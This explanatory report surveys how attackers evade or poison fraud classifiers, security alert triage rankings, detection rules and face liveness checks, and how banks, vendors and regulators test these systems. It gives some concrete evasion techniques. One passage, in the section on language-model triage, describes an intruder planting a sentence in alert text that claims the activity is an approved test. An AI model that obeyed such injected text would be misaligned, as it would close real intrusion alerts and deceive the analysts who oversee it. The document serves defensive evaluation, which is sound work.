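| Kaggle, a quarter of features controllable | Random forest | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Kaggle, a quarter of features controllable | Neural network | 88% | 96% | 26% |

In the Kaggle rows, the attacker knew another quarter of the features and did not know the remaining half.

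The simulator with unknown aggregates is the closest of these to ordinary card theft. There, over 4,000 attempts, the attack almost always evaded the neural network but did only slightly better than mimicry against the random forest. The two models had caught nearly the same share of ordinary simulated fraud, 81% for the network and 82% for the forest, so a bank comparing them on recall alone would not have seen this difference.

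Being able to change the aggregates again mattered more than knowing them. When the researchers gave the program the aggregates but still did not let it change them, its success rate over 4,000 attempts stayed at 28% against the forest and 97% against the network. They note that this may be partly because the simulator generates customers and terminals independently of each other.

The first 300 attempts matter most to a thief with a limited supply of cards. Over those attempts, the program's 80% success rate against the network means 60 refused payments, while its 24% rate against the forest means 228. If the thief loses a card with each refusal, the attack on the forest would be hard to sustain, and the program had hardly improved against the forest after thousands more attempts.

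The reward counts undetected frauds regardless of their value. A €2 payment earns as much as a €500 one, so the program is not trained to favor larger thefts. Carminati and colleagues reported the money stolen, which is a better measure of harm. Lunghi and colleagues also balanced their data to contain equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, whereas fraud makes up roughly 0.1–1% of real banking data.

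The simulated thief also has advantages that a real one might lack. He learns the result at once, and frequent attempts raise no alarm. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would need much adaptation before it threatened a real system. They are now studying whether a classifier can learn to rely mainly on features that the thief does not control or know.

### Changing numbers that no payment controls

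In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the fast gradient sign method, an attack developed for images, to a logistic regression using a Kaggle dataset of 284,807 payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The model's recall fell from 92% to 56%. A random forest misclassified 34 of the 36 frauds that had fooled the logistic regression.

A thief could not have made these changes. To protect customers' privacy, the data's publishers replaced every feature except the time and amount with 28 mathematical combinations of the original features. The attack shifted each combination by about 2.2. In one altered fraud shown by Fok and colleagues, the time moved by only 2.2 seconds and the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, so nearly all the effect must have come from the combinations. To reproduce the attack, a thief would need to know how the publishers built the combinations and then find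 a real payment, with a real history behind it, that gave the right value for all 28.

The transfer rate is much higher than the 16.1% that Carminati and colleagues measured with similar methods. The higher rate is based on only 36 frauds, and the two models were trained on the same data, which would make their mistakes more alike.

Changes larger than 2.2 did not reduce recall any further, probably because the attack stalled. When a logistic regression's predicted probability is very close to 0 or 1, the computed gradient can round to zero, which causes the same problem as the flat scores that misled Biggio and colleagues. Fok and colleagues suggest instead that the larger changes may have pushed the frauds too far from realistic values, but a larger step in the right direction always lowers a logistic regression's score, so every fraud should eventually pass. If the attack did stall, the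 model was even less robust than the 56% suggests, at least to changes in its features.

### Poisoning through retraining

Customers' habits change, so banks retrain their models on recent payments. If a bank accepted a fraudulent payment and nobody reported it, that payment enters the training data labelled as legitimate.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that exploits the retraining of fraud models. The thief begins with frauds that his oracle predicts will go undetected. When the bank retrains its model on those that succeed, the model learns to treat such payments as normal for the victim, so he can gradually steal larger amounts. The bank adds the frauds to the training data itself, so the thief never has to touch the data or its labels. The usual defences against poisoning look for outliers, but these frauds resemble the victim's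 own payments.

The researchers simulated attacks on 30 victims, again using real bank data with synthetic fraud. A thief with full knowledge of the system stole up to a million euros without being noticed. Thieves with partial or no knowledge were detected between 55% and 91% of the time, but their attacks could last a couple of months and brought in between €41,995 and €388,342 on average. A customer would probably notice missing money within two months, and a single complaint would let the bank correct the labels and examine the other payments to the same recipient. The attack should therefore work best on accounts whose owners rarely check them.

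As a defence, Paladini and colleagues altered legitimate payments in ways a thief could, then retrained the model with the ones it missed labelled as fraud. Against thieves with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely and otherwise reduced the average amount stolen by 32% to 96%. It helped the active-learning detector less and occasionally made it worse. The retraining also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

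### An accuracy figure that hardly moves

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The model catches 800 frauds, misses 200 and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 999,000 genuine payments, so its accuracy is about 99.48%.

Thieves then learn to evade the model, and its recall falls by half. It now catches 400 frauds and misses 600, 400 more than before, but its accuracy falls only to 99.44%. A model that accepted every payment would be 99.90% accurate, which is higher than this model's accuracy before or after the attack.

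| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 400 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 600 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | 99.48% | 99.44% |

In published tests, models have had high accuracy while missing many frauds. BankSealer was 98.4% accurate on data where it caught only 11.5% of the frauds. Fok and colleagues reported 99% accuracy both before and after their attack, although the share of frauds the model missed rose from 8% to 44%.

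Investigators might notice the change sooner, because the share of their alerts that turn out to be fraud falls from about one in seven to one in thirteen. But they could mistake it for a quiet month, since total alerts also drop from 5,795 to 5,395. The bank can't calculate recall until it learns about the frauds it missed, and it discovers many of those only when customers complain.

The defence that Paladini and colleagues tested also raised false positives. If this bank adopted it and saw the increases they reported, it would wrongly flag about 670 to 4,130 more genuine payments. Even if the defence caught all 400 frauds lost to evasion, the upper figure would mean more than ten extra false positives for each fraud caught.

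### How banks test their models

None of these four studies attacked a live bank system. BankSealer was in use at a bank, but Carminati and colleagues attacked an offline copy using stored transfers. The other studies used models that the researchers had trained themselves. Evidence of how well a working fraud system resists attack would have to come from banks, but their own tests mostly have a different purpose.

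In the basic test, the bank trains a model on past payments up to a certain date, runs it on later ones and compares its decisions with what turned out to be fraud. This is a good way to find out whether the model copes with ordinary change. But the fraudsters in the historical data were responding to the bank's old model, so the test can't show how they would respond to the new one. The records are also incomplete, because the bank may never learn whether a payment the old system refused was genuine.

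A bank can also compare models on live payments. It can have the new model score each payment while the old one still makes the decisions, so the new model's mistakes harm nobody. But fraudsters can't adapt to a model that has no effect on them. If the bank instead lets the new model decide a small share of payments, some fraudsters will encounter it, and the bank can watch whether the new model's recall declines over the following weeks.

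In the United States, bank regulators also expect someone independent to examine important models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers non-generative AI but excludes generative models and simple handwritten rules, so it applies to the model in a fraud system but not to many of the rules used alongside it.

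The guidance describes validation as a check on a model's design, a comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring while it is in use. Testers may use data from a later period than the training data and compare the model with others. Experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life. A bank should also validate models it buys from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

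The guidance does not mention adversarial testing. It lists changes in products, clients and market conditions among the reasons to monitor a model, but not attempts to defeat the model. Its principles are broad enough that a validation team could still treat evasion as a limitation of a fraud model and test for it, but the team would be doing so by choice. The guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, confirms that banks will not face criticism merely for departing from it. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap either, because it does not class financial fraud detection as high-risk.

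In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, aimed mostly at generative systems and autonomous agents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may look more closely at systems that release fraud holds. Non-generative models remain under the existing guidance, as Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes. An AI agent that releases a suspicious payment could therefore receive closer scrutiny than the model that flagged it.

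Simulated fraud comes closest to an adversarial test. The bank adds invented frauds to real payment records and counts how many the model catches. Carminati and colleagues defined each invented fraud by the total to steal, the number of transfers and the time available. For example, stealing €10,000 in 24 transfers over one day means sending about €417 every hour. They also distinguished frauds sent from the thief's device from those that hijack a session on the victim's device. Hijacked sessions are harder to detect because the connection looks normal.

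Testing on a fixed set of simulated frauds shows only how the model handles attacks that somebody has already thought of. The random forest caught 96.2% of such frauds but missed about 60% of those chosen with an oracle. To measure the second rate, a bank would have to simulate a thief who reacts to the model. A bank can do this much more easily than any outsider because it already has the model, the customers' histories and its records of past fraud, and it can run the test offline without risking anybody's money.

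## Alert triage in security operations

Analysts in a security operations centre defend an organisation's computers. Many kinds of detector send them alerts about suspicious activity, and because they cannot investigate every alert, they have to choose which ones to pursue, a process called triage. Fraud investigators at a bank have the same problem and can check only the payments that score highest. An intruder who cannot avoid setting off an alert may still succeed if nobody reads it in time.

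### How alerts become a queue

A large organisation may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false positives, according to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025). The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. At that rate, a centre with 2,000 alerts a day would see one from a real attack about every five days.

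Machine learning can shorten the queue in several ways. A filter closes almost certainly harmless alerts before anyone sees them. Correlation software groups alerts that share a computer, a file or a user into one incident, so an analyst reads them together. A ranking model then puts the most urgent incidents first. The phishing detector that sent its uncertain pages to analysts also did a simple kind of triage.

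Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe the ranking model in Microsoft Defender, which tens of thousands of organisations use. It borrows its method from search engines. It treats an incident as a collection of components, such as "high severity", the name of a detector or "involves a domain controller", and calculates

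score = Σ rarity(c) × frequency(c)

where the sum runs over the incident's different components c. A component that appears in few incidents across Microsoft's customers has a high rarity. The frequency term grows more slowly with each repetition, so a noisy detector that fires fifty times does not swamp everything else. Microsoft's security researchers can also lower the weight of components that are rare but unimportant.

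The score depends only on the incident itself and past data, but the incident's place in the queue also depends on the other incidents in the queue.

### An intrusion that drops out of sight

Suppose a security operations centre receives 2,000 alerts a day and its analysts can read only the 100 ranked highest. A real intrusion raises an alert that ranks 60th, so they would read it. The intruder then sets off 80 decoy alerts with harmless actions that look more alarming than the intrusion. The real alert falls to 140th and nobody reads it, even though the detector flagged the intrusion and the alert's score hasn't changed.

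He did not need that many. If the alert's original rank is r, the number of decoys ranked above it is m and the analysts can read k alerts, they reach it only when

r + m ≤ k

With r = 60 and k = 100, 41 decoys that score above the real alert are enough to push it out of the top 100. The attacker can use them to raise the threshold, which is the score of the hundredth alert, whereas in ordinary evasion the attacker has to get a score below a fixed threshold.

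The usual measures miss this attack. Suppose a tester stages ten intrusions on ten separate days, first without decoys and then with 80 decoys above each one:

| | No decoys | 80 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that raised an alert | 10 | 10 |
| Ranks | 5, 12, 20, 33, 41, 60, 75, 90, 150, 400 | 85, 92, 100, 113, 121, 140, 155, 170, 230, 480 |
| Intrusions that analysts read | 8 | 3 |

Recall, measured as the share of intrusions that raised an alert, is 100% in both columns, but the share whose alerts analysts read falls from 80% to 30%. A test of triage should therefore measure the chance that analysts with limited capacity read the alert for a real attack while an attacker is trying to prevent it. Ndichu and colleagues recommend something close to the part of this test that concerns capacity. They would judge a ranking by its top k places, with k matched to the analysts' daily caseload.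 They also define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. This rate covers all alerts, not just those for real attacks, and leaving 95% of alerts unread would be harmless if the other 5% always included the real attack.

Analysts can also read an alert too late. If they clear the backlog on Thursday, an alert from Monday counts as read, even though the intruder may have stolen the data on Tuesday.

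Decoys are risky for the intruder because 80 alarming alerts in one day might prompt a search of the whole network. Grouping also helps the defender. If all the decoys come from one computer, correlation software may merge them into a single incident, and the intrusion drops only from 60th to 61st. But if the software merges the intrusion into the same incident, an analyst who checks a few decoys and closes the incident as a false alarm also closes the real alert.

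### A game between analyst and attacker

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker who adapts to how analysts choose which alerts to investigate. The defender can investigate only a limited number of alerts in each period, and the attacker can carry out only a limited number of attacks. Each attack triggers certain types of alerts, which mix with false ones. An attack succeeds if the defender investigates none of its alerts in that period, and the defender's loss depends on the attack.

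The attacker sees which alerts are waiting, remembers which ones the defender inspected before and knows the defender's policy. But the policy is randomized, so he does not know what the defender will inspect next.

The method searches for a good policy by training the two sides against each other. Each side starts with a few simple policies, and a program calculates the best mixture of them. Reinforcement learning then finds each side a new policy that does well against the other's mixture. The program adds the new policies and recalculates, and the process repeats until neither side gains much from a new policy. In the experiments this took fewer than 15 rounds.

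One case study used Suricata, an open-source program that detects network attacks with handwritten signatures, and a public recording of traffic from a small test network. According to an extended version that Tong and colleagues posted in 2019, the network had only ten ordinary desktops, so they multiplied the average number of false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger organisation. That gave about 91,800 false alerts every half hour, of which the defender could inspect 1,000 in the main tests.

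Investigating alerts in Suricata's own priority order was the worst policy tested. Two types of alert in the top priority class produced 48,100 false alarms per period, enough to use up the defender's whole budget 48 times. A defender who followed the order strictly would never have reached four of the seven attacks, because they raised no alerts of either type. One of the four was Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory.

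Inspecting a different type instead leaves other types unchecked. In an average period, Heartbleed raised 4 alerts of a type that also had 1,600 false ones. A defender who inspects 1,000 alerts of that type at random has about a 2% chance of missing all four. But an attacker who knows this can switch to a denial-of-service attack, whose 24 alerts are all of another type. Splitting the 1,000 inspections equally between the two types catches Heartbleed about 78% of the time and the denial-of-service attack about 96% of the time, but leaves none for the other five types.

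The learned policy did 50% better than spreading inspections evenly over the alert types, which did much better than following Suricata's priorities. When the defender misjudged the attacker's budget, the learned policy lost only about 5% of its performance.

The second case study used the public card-payment data that Fok and colleagues later attacked. The learned policy usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%. It lost once, by 7%, to an earlier game-theoretic method when the attacker simply chose the most damaging attacks within its budget. A cleverer attacker could make that earlier method perform nearly 21% worse.

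These results support making the selection of alerts for analysts somewhat unpredictable, but random selection alone is a weak defence. In the worked example, reading 100 of 2,080 alerts at random would find the intrusion only about 5% of the time. Tong and colleagues' policy did well because it also took account of which attacks raise which alerts and how many alerts were waiting. However, they assumed that an analyst who opens a real alert always recognises it, which a tired analyst may not. They also didn't test attacks meant purely to waste analysts' time.

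### Staying out of the queue, or near the bottom

An intruder can also try to avoid triggering alerts. Many organisations collect records from all their computers in one system and search them with expert-written rules. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined 292 rules from Sigma, a popular public collection, for detecting suspicious programs starting on Windows. They ran each malicious command, checked that the rule detected it, and then tried to rewrite the command so that it did the same thing without triggering the rule.

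With small changes to the commands, the researchers could evade 110 rules completely and another 19 in part, or 44% of the total. One rule looked for a download command with the option "-O" but missed the same option written as "--remote-name". Another looked for the network address 127.0.0.1 but missed it when written as the single number 2130706433. Twelve other rules failed even on the commands they were meant to catch.

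If an intrusion trips only one rule, evading that rule keeps the intrusion out of the queue. Most intrusions involve several steps and can trip several rules, so evading one may only lower the incident's rank. Suppose three alerts contribute 40, 30 and 20 points to an incident. If the intruder rewrites one command to avoid the first alert, the incident's score falls from 90 to 50, which may put it below the last incident that analysts read. Public rules also make decoys easier to create, because an attacker can test on his own computer which harmless commands trigger alerts.

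Uetz and colleagues built a classifier, AMIDES, to catch such rewritten commands by comparing new events with both the rules and known harmless activity. In a test using four weeks of records from a network of more than 50,000 users, it caught 70% of 512 evasions with no false alerts. That is an impressive result for busy analysts, but the researchers had written the evasions to defeat the rules, so the test did not measure how well AMIDES catches evasions designed to defeat it.

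Other detectors learn what normal activity looks like. They turn a computer's records into a provenance graph, a map of which program started which other program, opened which file or contacted which server. They flag a graph that differs too much from past ones. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) attacked five such research detectors by mimicry. The intruder leaves the attack unchanged but adds activity copied from normal programs. An intruder who has taken over a web browser, for instance, can make it start extra processes that read the same files and contact servers in the same way as an ordinary browser does.

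The mimicry works because the detectors summarise the graph instead of comparing it in full. As a simplified example, suppose a detector cuts the graph into small pieces and measures the share that look unusual. An attack with 40 unusual pieces out of 100 stands out, but after the intruder adds 3,900 normal pieces, the unusual share falls to 1%. On more than 100 attack samples, the mimicry evaded all five detectors every time. A general-purpose program for attacking graph classifiers ran for seven days against one of the simplest detectors and never succeeded, so the mimicry's success depended on knowing how the detectors summarise a graph.

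Mimicry is even easier in triage than these tests suggest, because the intruder's activity can still look unusual, as long as it looks less unusual than the hundredth alert in the queue.

One of the five detectors, ProvDetector, has its own small queue. It ranks the chains of events in a graph by rarity and examines only the rarest few. In principle, an intruder could push their own chain off that list by adding harmless chains that are rarer. *Cutting the Fuse* reports a related weakness in tools that rank alerts by event frequency, because intruders who use a computer's ordinary system commands leave few rare events to find.

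Newer detectors have done better against the published mimicry attack. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) added between 1,000 and 5,000 disguising connections to its graphs and found that accuracy fell modestly and the attacks were still visible. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection from a system that learns how each kind of program should behave, so copied activity that doesn't suit the program looks more suspicious. Both tests reused an attack that Goyal and colleagues had designed for older detectors. An intruder who knew ProvAgent's method could try copying only activity that suits the program.

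All these detectors rely on records that haven't been tampered with. *Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (2026), a review of detection on individual computers, notes that an intruder can undermine a detector's otherwise correct conclusions by deleting or back-dating records, and that most recent detectors are built on the assumption that intruders can't do this.

### Microsoft's triage recommendations

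Microsoft has published more about its triage models than most vendors have. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that grades incidents as true positives, false positives or "benign positives", which means the detector was right about what happened but the activity was harmless or merely informative. The model is a random forest, like PDFrate, and Microsoft retrains it every week on grades that customers' analysts gave to earlier incidents. It recommends a grade only when its confidence meets a threshold set for 90% precision, so it grades about 41% of incidents.

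Of the 1,149 real attacks in the test, the model graded 220, or 19%, as harmless or false alarms. Freitas and Gharib call this kind of error rare, at 2.4%, but that figure is a share of all 9,160 incidents, most of which were not attacks. The confidence threshold may remove some of these errors before an analyst sees them, but the 19% would matter to a centre that closed incidents on the model's advice.

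GUIDE is a public dataset of a million incidents from about 6,100 organisations over two weeks, each graded by a customer's analyst. It is valuable because most other public data comes from staged attacks on small networks. But it includes only graded incidents, so it omits the ones nobody had time to read, which matter most here.

The evaluation compared recommendations with analysts' past grades, used Microsoft experts' judgments of whether suggested similar incidents were relevant, and counted customers' reactions, but it did not include an adversary. Two possible attacks would be worth testing, though nobody has shown that either works. The model adds up the numerical features of all the alerts in an incident, so an intruder might change the grade by setting off extra alerts on the same computer. An intruder might also set off one kind of alert harmlessly for weeks, until analysts routinely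 grade it as false and the model learns to do the same.

Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim discuss attacks on the newer ranking model in more detail. They acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the components that carry the most weight, or make a component look common by flooding the past data with it. Suppose a component appears in 100 of a million incidents. Its rarity, defined as ln((N + 1)/(n + 1)) for n appearances among N incidents, is 9.2. If an attacker creates 10,000 more incidents containing it, its rarity drops to 4.6, and the component counts half as much for every customer in the region. Graham-Cumming's decoys weakened spam words in much the same way. Microsoft watches for sudden changes in how often components appear and can return to an earlier version of the model.

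Their list of threats does not mention decoys that fill the queue, and the evaluations they list do not include an attacker. Experts approved 92.8% of the incidents that the model placed in the top ten at 1,000 organisations, and analysts opened alert details 17.5% more often than when they worked in order of severity. Neither measure would detect a real attack ranked 140th, and a convincing decoy that analysts clicked on would raise the second.

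The same team added experts' priority labels to 9,980 GUIDE incidents from 499 organisations, about 20 for each queue. Researchers could run a better test by inserting decoy incidents into those queues and counting how many of the urgent incidents fall below a given position.

### What public evaluations count

MITRE's product tests, described earlier, have begun to account for analysts' time. In the 2024 round, MITRE added harmless background activity to its staged attacks and tracked false positives, as the research firm Forrester explains in *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. According to *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024), by the vendor Palo Alto Networks, the round included 20 harmless actions that products were not supposed to flag.

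ThreatDown, another vendor that took part, reported that its product raised 504 alerts, while the average for the 19 vendors was over 60,520. A few very noisy products could account for much of that average, and Forrester called the volume from some vendors "ridiculous". At 100 alerts a day, a team would need five days to read 504 alerts and about 20 months to read 60,520. A product that raises that many alerts gives its owner little protection, even if it detects every step of an attack.

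Even testers can find it difficult to decide what counts as a false positive. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes a later round in which three vendors blocked harmless activity in one test, and MITRE dropped another test because it was too hard to tell an administrator's legitimate changes from an attacker's.

Counting alerts discourages vendors from flagging all activity to catch every attack. But the total does not show where the real alerts ranked in the queue, and the testers chose background activity that was harmless, without trying to draw attention away from the attack. The 2024 format also let vendors spend a day changing their settings and then repeat the detection tests, but it did not let the attacker adapt.

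Ndichu and colleagues searched the main computer-science indexes for work from 2015 to 2026 and kept 119 of 1,842 records. They found persistent gaps in adversarial testing and in validation under working conditions. Only a small part of the 87 studies at the core of their survey had evidence from a working security operations centre.

### When a language model does the triage

Microsoft's Copilot for Security uses a random forest classifier to assign triage grades and a language model to write incident summaries. A language model can also do the grading. If it returns only "close" or "escalate" for each alert, testers can measure it like any other classifier, by staging attacks and counting how many produce an alert that an analyst reads.

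A language model used for triage has an additional weakness, because alerts often quote text that the intruder wrote, such as a file name or a command. Uetz and colleagues showed how freely an intruder can reword a command without changing what it does. The intruder could therefore include a sentence saying that the activity is an approved test. The same kind of prompt injection worked against language models used as phishing detectors, but in triage it could close the only alert about an intrusion.

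A triage system does more than classify alerts when it decides which records to search, writes explanations that analysts rely on, or disconnects computers from the network. An intruder could then try to make it write a misleading summary of a correctly graded alert, or use decoys to make it disconnect an important server. For such tools, Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how often the model invents facts, how well it resists prompt injection and whether it saves analysts time, and auditing its permissions. Each part of such a system also needs its own tests. ProvAgent, for example, passes its detector's findings to a group of cooperating AI agents for investigation. Its mimicry experiment measured whether the detector still noticed the attack, so it does not show whether an intruder could mislead the agents.

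## Face recognition and liveness checks for identity

Many banks and government services let new users prove who they are from home. The user photographs an identity document with a phone and takes a selfie or a short video. One program compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. A second program, the liveness check, tests whether a living person was in front of the camera. Someone who fools both can open an account in a victim's name, which can lead to the payment fraud described earlier.

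Two US agencies have staged attacks on these products and published the error rates, so the public evidence is much better than for bank fraud models. But most of it concerns objects held up to a camera, and an attacker can also feed a false video directly into the software.

### What each check can stop

The matching program turns each face into a numerical template, measures how similar the two templates are, and accepts the user if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 such programs in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Ten met all of its minimum requirements, according to *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update. Three others wrongly rejected more than half of the pairs that showed the same person.

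Impostors are more likely to pass when they can choose whom to impersonate. When the impostor and the victim were demographically similar, the median program's error rate was 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 programs had an acceptable rate. By the company Shufti's own count, its program, one of the better ones, made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. Error rates for random pairs of people understate the risk, because a thief with many stolen documents can pick the portrait that looks most like him.

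A thief who holds a photo of the victim up to the camera has little trouble passing the face match, because the photo shows the victim, so only the liveness check can stop him. If he shows his own face, he passes the liveness check but must resemble the victim closely enough to pass the face match.

An attacker can pass both the face match and even an excellent liveness check by putting his own portrait on a forged document. The service can then stop him only by recognising the forgery. DHS tested how well seven document checkers do this. None was robust and only one met the security target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

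### In front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake face, such as a printed photo, a video on a tablet or a silicone mask. Fake fingers made of a plastic-like material fooled early fingerprint readers in the same way, and altered road signs can similarly mislead the cameras in cars.

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's picture with another one before the software analyses it, so the false face never passes in front of the camera. On a computer, he can install a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera but that plays whatever video he chooses. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European standards body CEN, gives the example of a deepfake video, fed in through a virtual webcam, that puts the victim's face on the attacker's head.

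An injected video has no paper edge, tablet glare or mask seams, so a product could catch every photo and mask in a test and still accept an injected video. Injection is also easier to repeat. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* describe presentation attacks as mostly manual and small in scale, whereas someone who has found a way to inject one video can inject thousands. The article also cites a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028, from a market report that Biometric Update helped produce. That figure does not show how many of the attacks would succeed.

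### Two error rates and a misleading average

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing how well products detect presentation attacks. A companion standard lists nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system. The series covers only the first, the camera, so it excludes injection attacks, which happen at the second.

The standard defines two error rates:

APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks

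BPCER = genuine users rejected as attacks / all genuine users

APCER stands for "attack presentation classification error rate" and BPCER for "bona fide presentation classification error rate". In the terms used earlier for spam filters, APCER is one minus recall and BPCER is the false-positive rate. A stricter threshold lowers APCER and raises BPCER.

Suppose a laboratory tests a product on 1,000 genuine users and 1,000 attacks. The product rejects 40 of the users, so its BPCER is 4%. The attacks turn out as follows:

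| Attack | Attempts | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Video on a tablet | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Mask | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% |

A buyer who read only the last row would think the product stopped about 97% of attacks, but a criminal who knew the figures would use a mask and get through two times in five. The average also depends on how many attacks of each type the laboratory staged. If the laboratory had tested another 800 printed photos and the product had missed 1% of those too, the overall APCER would have fallen to 2.2% without any change to the product.

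The worst result, 20 successes in 50 attempts, is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Masks also cost more than photos, so a service that guards small sums may never face a mask attack. But the average assumes that attackers use each method in the same proportion as the laboratory did, when they can choose their method.

### NIST's test of 82 programs

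The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, invited developers worldwide to submit liveness software in January and February 2023. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reported results for 82 programs from 45 developers. All were passive, meaning they judge a photo or video without asking the user to do anything. Active products ask for an action, such as blinking or turning the head.

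NIST ran the programs on about 20,000 stored records of attacks, mostly photos, and 21,000 of genuine users. The attacks were of nine types, all already described in public, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST at first planned to keep every type secret so that developers couldn't tune their software to the test, but it later named only those that several developers' programs detected well.

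The table shows results on photos for impersonation attacks. Each figure comes from the program that did best on that attack, so figures in different rows and columns often come from different programs.

| Attack | Photos | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine users are rejected | Genuine users rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
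| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Type 7, undisclosed | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Type 1, undisclosed | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Type 4, undisclosed | 619 | 13% | 20% |

Ngan and colleagues suggest using the first error column for automatic border gates, where fraud is rare and delays are a nuisance, and the second for access to bank accounts, where fraud is expensive. To miss no more than 1% of attempts at the hardest attack, a bank would have to turn away one genuine customer in five, even with the best program in the test. A bank's task is harder than the test, because it must choose a threshold for attacks it has not seen, whereas NIST could set one for a single known type of attack.

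An average can also hide a weakness. If a product equalled the best program in the table on every type of attack while rejecting 1% of genuine users, it would miss only 2.7% of all the attacks, leaving out the zoomed pictures, but 13% of type 4 attacks.

Programs seemed to detect photos and screens reliably in NIST's ordinary tests, where the camera could usually see the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST zoomed in so that the edges and hands were out of view, error rates rose for every program, in some cases a great deal. Some programs had presumably learned to recognise the tablet's frame more than the false face on it. An attacker could exploit this simply by moving the tablet closer to the camera.

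NIST separately tested 27 of the programs on people trying to hide their own identity, for example to open a second account after a ban. The best missed 62% of type 4 attacks when it rejected 1% of genuine users. The programs were generally worse at this task than at detecting impersonation, even when the pictures were identical.

Ngan and colleagues found that adding together the scores of four of the more accurate programs gave better results than the best single program on every type of impersonation attack. Many programs also made fewer mistakes with a video than with a single photo from the same session. A bank could make both improvements without new research, though running four products costs more than running one.

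### Homeland Security's trials with volunteers

Stored pictures cannot show whether an ordinary person can get through a check. In 2024, DHS tested six active and 15 passive products in the forerunner to its rally. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that 661 volunteers of varied backgrounds took selfies on iPhones and Android phones. DHS tested the active products on people in real time and the passive ones on samples collected beforehand. It wanted products to miss fewer than 3% of attacks and reject fewer than 3% of genuine users. It also recorded each product's highest rate of missed attacks (APCER) across phones and attack types, since an average can hide a high rate on one phone or attack type.

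No active liveness product met the limit on errors with genuine users. The median product accepted 85% of genuine users and the worst accepted 41%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. People aged 46 and over failed 20% of the time, compared with 9% for younger adults. The products took about 22 to 40 seconds. Much of the trouble was probably with following instructions, since the median passive product made no errors with genuine users.

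DHS tested liveness checks with more than 1,200 presentation attacks, which are attempts to fool the camera with a fake such as a printed photo. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. The median product missed 2% of printed photos and screens. One missed 88% of them, even though NIST had found a year earlier that several programs could detect such attacks almost perfectly.

Products also did worse against more sophisticated attacks. The six active products were each tested on two kinds of phone, giving 12 combinations. Ten of these met the security limit for the simplest class of attack, but only six did for the two harder classes.

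The results of the 2025 rally came out in March 2026 and covered six active and 12 passive products. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive products met the requirement for accepting genuine users, but only one, from Paravision, met the requirement for stopping attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Some of the others might have stopped more attacks with a stricter threshold, but they would also have rejected more genuine users.

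Three of the six active products met the security requirement. One of the three, from Idemia, was also the only active product to meet every other requirement. It missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. Another of the three stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users, above the 5% limit. At Idemia's rate, a service with a million genuine applicants would reject about 48,000 of them and need staff or a second procedure to handle those cases.

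### Testing for injection

None of these tests included injection. CEN published its specification in November 2024 because no national or international standard covered such attacks.

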